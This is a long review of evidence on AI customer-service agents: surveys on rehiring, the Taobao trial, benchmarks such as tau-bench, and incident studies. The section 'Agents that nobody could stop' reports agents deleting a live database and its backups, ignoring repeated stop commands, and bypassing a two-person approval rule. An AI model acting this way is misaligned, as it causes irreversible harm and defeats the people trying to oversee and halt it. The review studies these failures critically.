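Depending on the survey, about 32% to 68% of employers who say they cut jobs because of AI also say they have restored at least some of those jobs. The lower end deserves more weight because the results of Robert Half's two surveys and Orgvue's 2026 survey all fall between 32% and 34%. These three surveys could still share the same biases, since they all rely on what employers say and come from firms that benefit when employers worry about cutting too deeply.

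Multiplying this range by Gartner's 20% suggests that 6% to 14% of customer service organisations have cut staff because of AI and then restored some. This rough estimate mixes different groups of employers. It includes companies that rehired because they grew, and it leaves out those that dropped a planned cut or withdrew a system before cutting anyone. It also misses future reversals. Of the AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted from January 2025 to October 2026, 69% came in 2026, so many of the employers have had less than a year to reverse them.

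There is no comparable range for jobs. Visier's 5.3% covers people laid off for any reason, and Careerminds' 26% to 60% comes from a survey that conflicts with the others. No one has published a base rate for deployments themselves, either. To measure one, researchers would have to list AI deployments at launch, including those with no planned job cuts, and check a year or two later which systems were still running and who was doing the work.

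## Field experiments with AI in customer service

Employers who answer surveys can only guess what would have happened without AI. A field experiment removes much of that guesswork by giving AI to randomly chosen workers or customers and comparing them with the rest, who go without it. Wang and colleagues analysed the most detailed experiment on an AI agent in customer service, the Taobao trial. For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba let the agent handle some chats under workers' supervision, while a control group of workers handled every chat themselves.

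### How the Taobao trial worked

Alibaba used employee numbers to randomly divide 647 customer service workers into a treatment group of 302 and a control group of 345. They were remote gig workers who earned a fee for each chat and usually handled about three chats at once. The data cover 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the AI agent started.

The agent could take only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. More than half of the chats it took were about payments. It inferred the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked questions, and followed the same written procedures as the workers.

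Workers were randomly assigned to get the agent, so the two groups should have been alike, and their average ratings before the trial were close, at 3.54 and 3.57 out of 5. Wang and colleagues accounted for any remaining gap with difference-in-differences, which compares changes in ratings instead of their levels. Suppose the treated workers' average rating falls from 3.5 to 3.0 when the agent arrives, and the control group's falls from 3.6 to 3.5 over the same days. Something else, perhaps a badly run sale, probably lowered both groups' ratings by 0.1 points, so the agent's effect is −0.4, not −0.5.

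### Faster chats and lower ratings

According to the paper, the agent cut the average duration of eligible chats by 16.8%. That figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a reduction of about 15.5%. Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on the five-point scale.

Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2, so this is weak evidence that repeat contacts did not increase. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI agent may well have left slightly more problems unsolved than people did.

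The other 94% of chats improved a little. Ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 1.8%, although people still handled these chats from start to finish. In the activity logs, treated workers switched away from these customers less often, so the researchers conclude that the agent freed some of the workers' attention. Pay may have contributed too. Workers earned a quality bonus only on the chats that the agent could not take, which gave them a reason to focus their effort on those.

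Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. These totals look good partly because the agent had so few chats, so they don't show that it could take on more work without harm. If the two rating effects stayed the same, the agent would lower the overall rating once eligible chats exceeded about 18% of the total, since 0.18 × 0.412 roughly equals 0.82 × 0.091. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the benefit to the other chats might grow as the agent took over more work.

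### Four ways a chat could end

Workers took over from the AI agent in 65% of the eligible chats. They did so either unprompted or because software had flagged a request the agent couldn't handle (a technical escalation) or an unhappy customer (an emotional escalation). The table compares each group with similar chats that control workers handled alone. It shows durations as percentages, converted from logarithms.

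| How the chat went | Share of eligible chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The agent therefore finished only about 2% of all chats without help (35% of 5.8%). These chats were its greatest success by speed and containment, since they took half as long as a person would have needed and no worker had to step in. But they accounted for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, because they were much more common than emotional escalations. Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the agent communicated, since they came back no more often than others. Only 17%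 of chats received a rating, but that share was similar in both groups.

The figures in the table are weaker evidence than the overall results, because nobody randomised which chats escalated. For each of the agent's chats, the researchers looked for a control chat with the same type of problem and a similar customer, worker and opening message. But they could not tell from an opening message who would get angry later. Some customers who lost their temper with the agent would have done so with a person too, perhaps because their request was refused. Their matches in the control group include many people who stayed calm, so the drop of 0.93 probably overstates the harm.

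The same bias should raise ratings for the chats that never escalated, because the software and the supervisors had already removed many angry customers and difficult requests from this group. Ratings for these chats were still 0.86 points lower, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

### Why late handovers failed

The paper gives an example of a handover that worked. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. After three exchanges, when the customer was puzzled but not yet angry, a worker took over, found a service fee that the customer had not claimed, and refunded it.

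The worker usually joined much later in emotional escalations than in technical ones. The AI agent had already conducted 57% of the exchanges by then, compared with 35% in technical escalations. The software detected frustration from the customer's messages, so it could react only after the agent had frustrated the customer.

Workers also did less for these customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other escalated chats, and communicated proactively in 44% of cases, compared with about 57%. They showed as much empathy as usual but asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these customers as lost and stopped trying. The missing quality bonus can't explain the difference by itself, because workers tried harder in technical escalations, which also had no bonus.

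Earlier handovers would probably have helped, but the trial doesn't prove it. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted got better results than those who waited for the software's alarm, but they chose which chats to take and may have picked the easiest ones to save. Alibaba could test this by making the alarm more sensitive for a random half of chats.

An experiment in debt collection provides stronger evidence that a late handover to people leaves lasting damage. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially worse than people at getting borrowers to make overdue payments. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. A year later, however, borrowers who had first heard from the AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. A lender with very cheap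 AI calls might accept the 1% loss, which is only $5 on a $500 payment, but the later missed payments could cost it much more.

### Better menus and suggested replies

*Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied Taobao), examined a large telecommunications company that used a voice AI system to replace its phone menu rather than a person. Customers complained less afterwards. When the system misheard callers, complaints and requests for a person both rose, so a company running a trial could use the number of misheard calls as an early warning.

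The 2020 working paper of this study found no significant increase in requests to speak to a person, but the version published in 2023 found a temporary increase, along with a lasting fall in complaints. The study compared the voice system with a phone menu, so the fall in complaints doesn't show that the system could do an employee's job.

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) tested AI-suggested replies that agents could use to answer customers. A company gave its 138 chat agents access on different dates in 2021, and the researchers compared agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The agents' characteristics did not predict when they got access. Agents with the tool replied 22% faster and customers' mood improved, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. New agents gained the most. The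 effects stayed stable, perhaps partly because the developer didn't update the AI model during the study.

The tool helped much less with repeat complaints, which often came from recurring service failures such as missed deliveries. The suggestions could also backfire when a customer had just come from a failed chatbot, because a very quick reply from the human agent made the customer suspect another bot. Slower replies improved the customer's mood. A company that rewards its staff for speed would therefore encourage the wrong behavior after a chatbot fails.

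The Harvard summary advises executives not to replace human agents entirely, on the grounds that assistance gives better results than "automation alone". That may be true, but this experiment can't show it, because a person wrote or approved the replies in both groups.

Alibaba has also tested AI-written messages that workers could change or ignore, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that they made service faster. That experiment covered common after-sales problems, which accounted for 56.5% of customer service chats, whereas the AI agent in the 2024 trial was eligible to handle less than 6%. The suggested messages could therefore help with far more chats than the agent could at the time, though they saved workers less effort per chat than full automation would.

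### Where automation matched or beat people

Automation did well in job interviews, where the conversation was structured and a person made the final decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them also started work and stayed for at least a month, and those hired were no less productive, which suggests that recruiters had not simply become less selective.

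*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a research review, reports that the main comparison covered 53,660 applications, with limits including its use of a single recruitment provider and one labour market. Professional recruiters had not predicted the result, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). This is a reason not to judge readiness by experienced staff's opinions alone, since they can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

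Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to consistency. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, so two equally good applicants may give recruiters very different amounts of information. The AI covered topics more evenly while still responding to what each applicant said. But recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, and technical glitches disrupted about 7% of them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A company that counted only the interviews its recruiters no longer had to conduct would overstate the time saved.

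Sales chatbots have a longer record of strong results. In Luo and colleagues' 2019 experiment, when customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

A newer trial suggests that customers no longer react so badly. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared an AI sales agent called Javo, which told visitors it was an AI, with the human chat staff of 20 websites between May and September 2026. Of the visitors who chatted with the AI, 11.26% bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with the AI and 4.43 with people. A conversation cost 6 cents with the AI and $3.40 with a person, although the 6 cents covers only running and monitoring the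 system.

These results are impressive, but Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, founded the company that sells Javo. The study also had no public registration or independent statistical review. The comparison covers only visitors who started a chat. The human and AI chat windows looked different, so different kinds of visitors may have used them, and randomisation does not correct for that.

Two of the revenue results are also odd when taken together. Across a larger group of sites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chat agent, and by 16.9% compared with the same chat window running GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. This implies that the general-purpose model reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no agent. An irritating chatbot could reduce revenue, but a 6% drop seems large when only about 8% of visitors ever wrote to it.

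If the results hold up, they also show that one system's success is weak evidence that another will succeed. Visitors who chatted with Javo converted 21.6% more often than those who chatted with GPT-5.2, even though both systems had the same tools and product data. If that ratio applies to the 20 staffed sites, GPT-5.2 would have sold about 18% less than their employees. A company could read that AI matches human sales staff, install a different model and get a much worse result.

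In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, reports results for five support agents it used with real customers. The paper measures quality with a score based on whether customers say, right after a contact, that they would recommend the service. Each new agent beat the version before it in randomised tests. Self-service improved most in card delivery, where the share of customers who did not need a person rose by 29 percentage points. The original bot could only look up information and transfer customers, but its successors could track a card and reissue it.

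In four of the five areas, the agents scored 1 to 10 points below Nubank's expert staff. In debt management, the gap was 23.6 points. Choi and colleagues, using a quite different kind of evidence, also found AI weak at debt collection. The comparison with Nubank's staff was not randomised. As at Klarna, staff probably get the harder cases, so the gap on identical cases could be wider.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise its quality score by giving up some self-service, for example by passing frustrated customers straight to human agents. Nubank added frustration detection and early escalation to its card delivery agent. A containment target discourages managers from making this change, even though the Taobao results suggest it is one of the more valuable ones.

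Measures of speed and containment also leave out staff morale. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a study by Zhang and Narayandas at a meal delivery company, found that an AI tool improved the mood of agents who worked only on chat. It worsened the mood of agents who also worked in other channels, apparently because working without the tool now seemed worse by comparison. If unhappy agents leave, the company may lose the people it needs for its hardest calls.

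### What a trial of a few weeks cannot show

Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended. The seven-day window for counting repeat contacts was still open for customers from the trial's last week, so the company could not have had complete data on repeat contacts when it decided. The rollout also left it without a control group, so it could not learn whether customers got used to the agent, complained more or shopped elsewhere.

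Short trials can make an AI system look worse or better than it is. The telecommunications company's voice system looked worse at first because the extra demand for human agents was temporary. In debt collection, a test that ended when human callers took over would have missed the payments that borrowers skipped later.

The Taobao design could also hide some of the agent's negative effects. Customers who came back could reach a worker in either group, so a chat the agent handled badly might have made work for the control group too. This would understate the difference between the groups. With so few eligible chats the effect was probably tiny, but it would grow with the agent's share of the work.

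The trial also didn't test a staff cut. A worker was responsible for every chat the agent took, and workers stepped in on nearly two-thirds of them. Treated workers didn't take on more chats at once than the control group. The results therefore help with deciding whether to switch the agent on under supervision, but they are very little evidence of how many workers Alibaba could do without. If it had let some go, the remaining workers would have had less time to step in early or to give other customers more attention.

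The agent dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer agent would probably cause fewer technical escalations and could handle more than 6% of chats. It might also communicate better, which would raise the ratings of the chats it finishes alone. Better models will not necessarily fix the late handovers, which also depended on when the alarm went off and how hard workers tried afterwards. Alibaba could have learned more by keeping a few dozen of its roughly 38,000 service workers off the system for another six months.

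## Laboratory tests of AI agents and what they leave out

A live trial like Alibaba's exposes real customers to an agent's mistakes. Developers therefore usually start with a simulation, where they can repeat the same request many times without putting customers at risk. Public tests of this kind, called benchmarks, give every model the same tasks. A benchmark score is one of the easiest pieces of evidence to get before deployment, because it is often available before a company has bought anything.

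### A customer-service test, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. (The first letter is the Greek tau.) They worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. One of the shop tasks runs like this:

1. A language model plays a customer, Mei Davis. Its instructions are to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts.
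2. The agent reads the shop's written policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis therefore can't have both.
3. The agent talks to Davis and uses software tools to look up and change records. It can't see the customer's instructions.
4. After the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result. The agent passes only if it returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and told Davis both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

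Because the test checks the database, an agent gets no credit for claiming a refund it never made. But an agent can break policy and still pass. Yao and colleagues point out that it could process the return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

The newest version includes a harder banking test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order the customer made them can fail.

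Test designers also have to block shortcuts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support, and makes the right action depend on what the agent finds in the records. Otherwise an agent might pass some tasks by always opening a new support ticket.

### The newest scores

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Leading models now routinely score above 80% on these older tests, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. On the harder banking tasks, the best model completed 25.5% in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. By December, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

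The best score has doubled in about nine months, though some of the rise may come from differences in how Sierra and Artificial Analysis ran the test. The ranking is much less meaningful, because Qwen3.8 Max led the next model by only 0.6 percentage points, or about half a task out of 97.

HANDBOOK.md, a second test of how well agents follow company rules, gives similar results. It covers five business areas, and the highest score on the leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is 52.3%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

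Agents also have more trouble with phone calls than with text chat. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* compared voice agents from three providers with text agents on the older kinds of task. Text models completed about 85% of tasks if they reasoned before answering and about 54% if they did not. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. They often failed at the identity check, because one misheard letter in a name or email address could block the rest of the call. A company that plans to automate its phone line should therefore not rely on a score from text chat.

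### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. To estimate it, testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and average this ratio over all tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, both runs succeed in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 80%.

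If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%.

Published results lie between these extremes. The table compares them with what independent attempts would give at the same average.

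| Test and model | One attempt | All attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | About 25% of eight | 2% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% of four | 0.4% |
| Banking, GPT-5.5 (later in 2026) | 37.4% | 20.6% of four | 2% |

After GPT-5.5 solves a banking task once, it has about a 55% chance of solving it on all of the next three attempts. That chance is much higher than it would be if the attempts were independent, but the model is still too inconsistent for a bank that wants to handle identical requests the same way.

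The pattern of failures also matters for planning. If an agent fails at random, a customer who tries again will probably succeed the second time. If it always fails on the same kind of request, trying again won't help, but the company can find those requests in testing and send them straight to a person.

Most customers make a request once, so the number of failures in a day depends on the one-attempt success rate. A pass^8 of 43% therefore doesn't mean that 57% of customers get a bad result. People also confuse pass^k with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) mistakenly defines pass^k this way. If attempts are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is over 99.99%, so a buyer should ask which measure a vendor is quoting.

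Laboratory tests also leave out how an agent's mistakes carry over into later work. *E-Bench* (2026) starts every attempt from a fresh copy of the database, which is a fair way to compare models. In a live service, an agent's mistake is still in the account when the customer next calls.

### Wrong answer keys and imitation customers

Some errors in an agent's score come from faults in the test. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University results page, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. At worst, an agent that handled every request properly would have scored 52%. Sierra has since corrected the older tasks.

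Faults can also raise scores. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's setup contained examples from the test. A company can reduce this risk by writing its own tasks from recent cases and keeping them private.

The simulated customers are harder to fix. Shi and colleagues had two people check 194 conversations, and only four contained a customer error serious enough to make the task impossible. This shows that the simulated customers stuck to their instructions, but not that they behave like real customers. Real customers may use slang, write unclearly or misunderstand their own problem, and Shi and colleagues list these as things their simulation lacks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests. The test also ends with the conversation, so it can't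 count customers who come back about the same problem a week later.

### Does reliability keep pace with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 airline tasks without known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general office and research skills. Each model tried each task five times. They also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they defined twelve measures in four groups:

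| Group | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | Low: models often fail tasks that they solve on other runs |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives tool failures, new formats and rewording | Mostly high, but rewording still causes failures in many models |
| Predictability | Whether a model's stated confidence matches its results | Better match overall, but mixed progress in telling successes from failures |
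| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months, their overall score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. This score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

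Part of the gap comes from the definition of reliability. If an agent solves a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the maximum, and one that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. A model that improves from no successes to four therefore becomes far more useful but gets a lower consistency score. The robustness scores for tool failures and new formats were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise. Agents also lose consistency points for reaching the right result by different routes, which matters to an auditor but probably not to a customer.

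The results are still good reason to run every task several times, because even the strong models in the study produced different outcomes on identical requests. They are weaker evidence about customer service in general, because they come from 26 airline tasks and one agent setup per test. Models released since mid-2026 may also do better.

The reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. On Taobao, a named worker supervised the agent and could catch such failures.

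A model's confidence could help decide which cases need a person, but Rabanser and colleagues asked for it after the agent had finished, which is too late to stop a mistake such as a wrong refund.

### Checking before the record changes

Chen and colleagues tested a way to catch errors earlier. After each customer message, a language model labels the conversation simple or complex. Complex conversations include those where the customer asks for several linked actions or gives a fallback, such as "exchange it if it's in stock, otherwise refund me". Once a conversation is labeled complex, the agent must check before changing any record that it has the right item, that the change respects everything the customer asked for, and that it won't block a later step. For example, cancelling an order too early can prevent an address change.

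They tried this on 114 shop tasks, 61 of which they had classed as containing this kind of conflict. The agent attempted each task four times and passed if it succeeded at least three times. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| Agent and simulated customer | All 114 tasks | 61 tasks with a conflict | Other 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, with Gemini 2.5 as customer | 67 → 74 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
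| GPT-5.5, with Gemini 2.5 as customer | 96 → 89 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5, with Gemini 3.5 as customer | 89 → 93 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

The extra checks helped with conflicts in all three setups, but with GPT-5.5 the agent lost 12 of the routine tasks and did worse overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks can dilute the benefit, but dilution cannot turn a gain into a loss. They also report that the system sent only conflict tasks down the stricter path, which makes the loss on routine tasks harder to explain. A company that adds such a safeguard should retest its ordinary requests as well as the difficult ones.

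The experiment also shows why sorting customers by their first message isn't enough. In the setup that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, most conversations that needed the stricter path looked routine at first. The conflict appeared later, when the customer changed their mind or the agent found that an item was out of stock.

### What researchers choose to measure

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that evaluations of AI agents favor technical measures at the expense of all others. They reviewed 84 papers and reports from 2023 to 2025 and found technical measures in 83%, safety measures in 53%, and human and economic measures in 30% each. Only 5% followed a system over time. If these numbers are right, buyers know much more about whether agents finish tasks than about whether customers trust the agents or companies save money by using them.

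The paper reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers, 87% of industry publications and 83% of the sample overall. These figures can't all be right if the two groups make up the whole sample, because the overall share would then have to lie between 87% and 96%. The human measures have the same problem, at 34% of academic papers, 57% of industry publications and 30% overall.

The evidence on business losses is weaker still. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues write that returns are often less than 25% of forecasts, and that measures such as repeat contacts routinely worsen by 15% to 40%. They cite a McKinsey report on the economic potential of generative AI for both claims, but that report is a forecast and a poor source for what later deployments achieved. They also cite an article about health systems' plans for 2025 for a claim that expected returns fall by 70% to 80%, but date the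 article to 2016. They date a newspaper report on the end of the McDonald's test to June 2020, a year before the test began.

The general complaint is more believable than these figures, because the omissions in a test like τ-bench are easy to see. Some newer benchmarks report more. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), for example, gives separate results for outcome, steps taken, policy compliance, and cost and speed, because agents with similar headline scores can differ widely on the rest. These results would help a company choose between agents, but they don't measure how customers react or how much work is left for employees.

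### Agents that nobody could stop

Incident records cover some of what these tests leave out. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported failures of chatbots and agents and sorted them into 12 types. (This is not the team that studied Taobao.) Three of the types concern what people could do once something had gone wrong:

- **Too little time to step in.** This happened in 60 incidents, 54 of them with highly autonomous systems. A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.
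- **A stop or handover that didn't work.** There were 42 of these. One user repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting emails from an inbox, but had to run to a computer and shut the program down, after losing more than 200 messages. An Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.
- **No way to repair the damage.** This also happened in 42 incidents. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back.

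These counts don't show how common such failures are, because they come from public reports, which favour dramatic cases, and there is no total number of deployments to compare them with. The collection is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

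The cases show why a better model may not be enough. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. The same model without permission to buy could only have returned a list. An approval step can also fail, because the person approving may stop paying attention. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off.

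A test like τ-bench doesn't measure how well a company can stop an agent or undo its changes. Its simulated customer has no stop button, and deleting a record in a test database harms nobody. A company could test both in a copy of its own system by asking an agent to cancel 50 orders, telling it to stop after ten, counting how many more it cancels, and then trying to restore the canceled orders. If the agent changes a record every two seconds and an employee needs 30 seconds to notice a problem, the agent will make 15 wrong changes in that time, even if the stop button works perfectly. A limit on changes per minute, or a delay before they take effect, would give the employee more time.

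### What a high score justifies

A high score on a well-made benchmark is a good reason to shortlist a model and try it under supervision on similar work. But it is weak evidence of how well the model will do different work, as the eating disorders charity NEDA found when it relied on a chatbot that researchers had tested for another use.

Even for similar work, small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an agent passes all 26 of the clean airline tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of an airline's real requests, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 different tasks with no failures. Running the same 26 tasks ten times each would not substitute for this, because the agent might fail on a kind of request that none of them includes.

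Even when an agent scores high, whether it may act without review also depends on how much harm its failures do and whether the company can reverse them. A high score alone doesn't justify cutting staff either, because the simulated shop has no queue and no employees.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. The banking tasks are deliberately intricate, so a model that completes half of them might still handle most of a bank's ordinary requests. A comparison with trained bank staff on the same 97 tasks would also help. But if an agent does badly on a fair sample of a company's own requests, with polite simulated customers and tools that always work, the company has little reason to expect it to do better in actual use.

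## Which warning signs predicted failure, and how to use them for AI agents

Phoenix's executives cancelled a pilot, the Commonwealth Bank relied on a few weeks of calls, and NEDA relied on a trial of a different task. All three now look like warning signs. Researchers can tell whether such signs predict failure only if they also look for them in deployments that lasted, and very few have done so.

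### Why failures alone cannot test a warning sign

Suppose companies make 100 deployments and roll back 20 of them. A researcher studies those 20 and finds that 16 showed a particular sign, such as a skipped test. It sounds like strong evidence that 80% of the failures had the sign, but its value depends on the other 80 deployments:

| Survivors that also showed the sign | Risk of rollback with the sign | Risk without it |
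|---|---|---|
| 60 of 80 | 16 of 76, or 21% | 4 of 24, or 17% |
| 20 of 80 | 16 of 36, or 44% | 4 of 64, or 6% |

If most companies skip the test and get away with it, a skipped test barely changes the 20% risk that every deployment has. If few survivors skipped it, the risk more than doubles. The general rule is:

odds with the sign = odds before × (share of failures with it ÷ share of survivors with it)

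The odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25, before accounting for the warning sign. The sign multiplies those odds by 1.07 in the first row and by 3.2 in the second.

In the earlier example, a company deciding whether to wait before cutting staff broke even at a 20% risk of failure. The first sign is almost useless to that company, because the risk is close to 20% either way (21% or 17%). With the second sign, the company should clearly wait if the sign is present, when the risk is 44%, and go ahead if it is absent, when the risk is 6%. But it shouldn't cancel every deployment that shows the second sign, because 20 of those 36 would have lasted.

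### What studies of cancelled systems can show

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled or paused. Most of the systems dealt with policing, welfare or child protection. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions, more than any other factor. Criticism from civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19.

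Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use and only nine after a pilot. Pilots may stop bad systems more often than this count shows, because the researchers found their cases through experts, news reports and public documents, and a pilot that ends quietly may not appear in any of them. The researchers also didn't include systems that lasted, so they couldn't check whether officials had fewer doubts about those. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, which would make that comparison possible.

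The causes a researcher finds also depend on where the cases come from. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compared 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents with 17 troubled systems that practitioners described in a survey. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of the 91 public cases but in 3 of the 17 survey cases. Development problems, such as poor data or poor model performance, contributed in about a quarter of the public cases and in 14 of the 17 survey cases. A company that learned only from public incidents would prepare for protests and lawsuits but could miss the problems that end projects before outsiders hear of them.

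Organisations continued with five of those 17 systems against the respondent's judgement. Development problems affected three of these five and 11 of the 12 abandoned systems. With so few systems, the difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents also chose the five because those systems had problems, and the comparison leaves out 23 other systems that respondents considered suitable.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) includes more systems that stayed in use. It covers 40 systems that people had campaigned against, of which organisations had abandoned 24 and still used 16. Organisations abandoned consumer products sooner than systems that governments used on people who didn't know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were easier to drop than systems that other work depended on. Press coverage and independent audits sped up the decision to abandon a system.

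These factors help predict whether an organisation will give in to criticism, which is different from whether its system works. A harmful system can stay in use for years if few people notice it. All 40 systems had attracted a campaign, so the study has no uncontroversial systems for comparison.

### A comparison that includes ordinary survivors

Medicine offers better data, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps records of the devices it approves. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 903 AI devices, 43 of which (4.8%) had been recalled. Only 13 of the recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study.

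Knowing that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study isn't enough to tell whether a missing study predicts recall. That also depends on how many of the other 860 devices had one. If half did, the recall rate would be 2.9% for devices with a study and 6.5% for those without. If only 30% did, the rate would be about 4.8% for both groups.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, modelled the risk of recall and found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. This gives the lack of a test in realistic use the best available support of any of the warning signs.

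The support is indirect. A recalled device often stays on the market, much as a company may keep its chatbot after bringing back staff. Where information is missing, the manufacturer may have run a study and not reported it. Manufacturers that test less may also be careless in other ways, in which case running a study would not by itself make their devices safer.

Half of the recalls came more than 1.2 years after approval, and a quarter came more than 2.9 years after, so an AI system that has lasted six months is not yet a reliable example of success.

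Other signs may be too common among working systems to predict failure well. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that seven had no explicit evaluation criteria and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. If most of these products last, neither practice strongly predicts failure.

### The signs in the main cases

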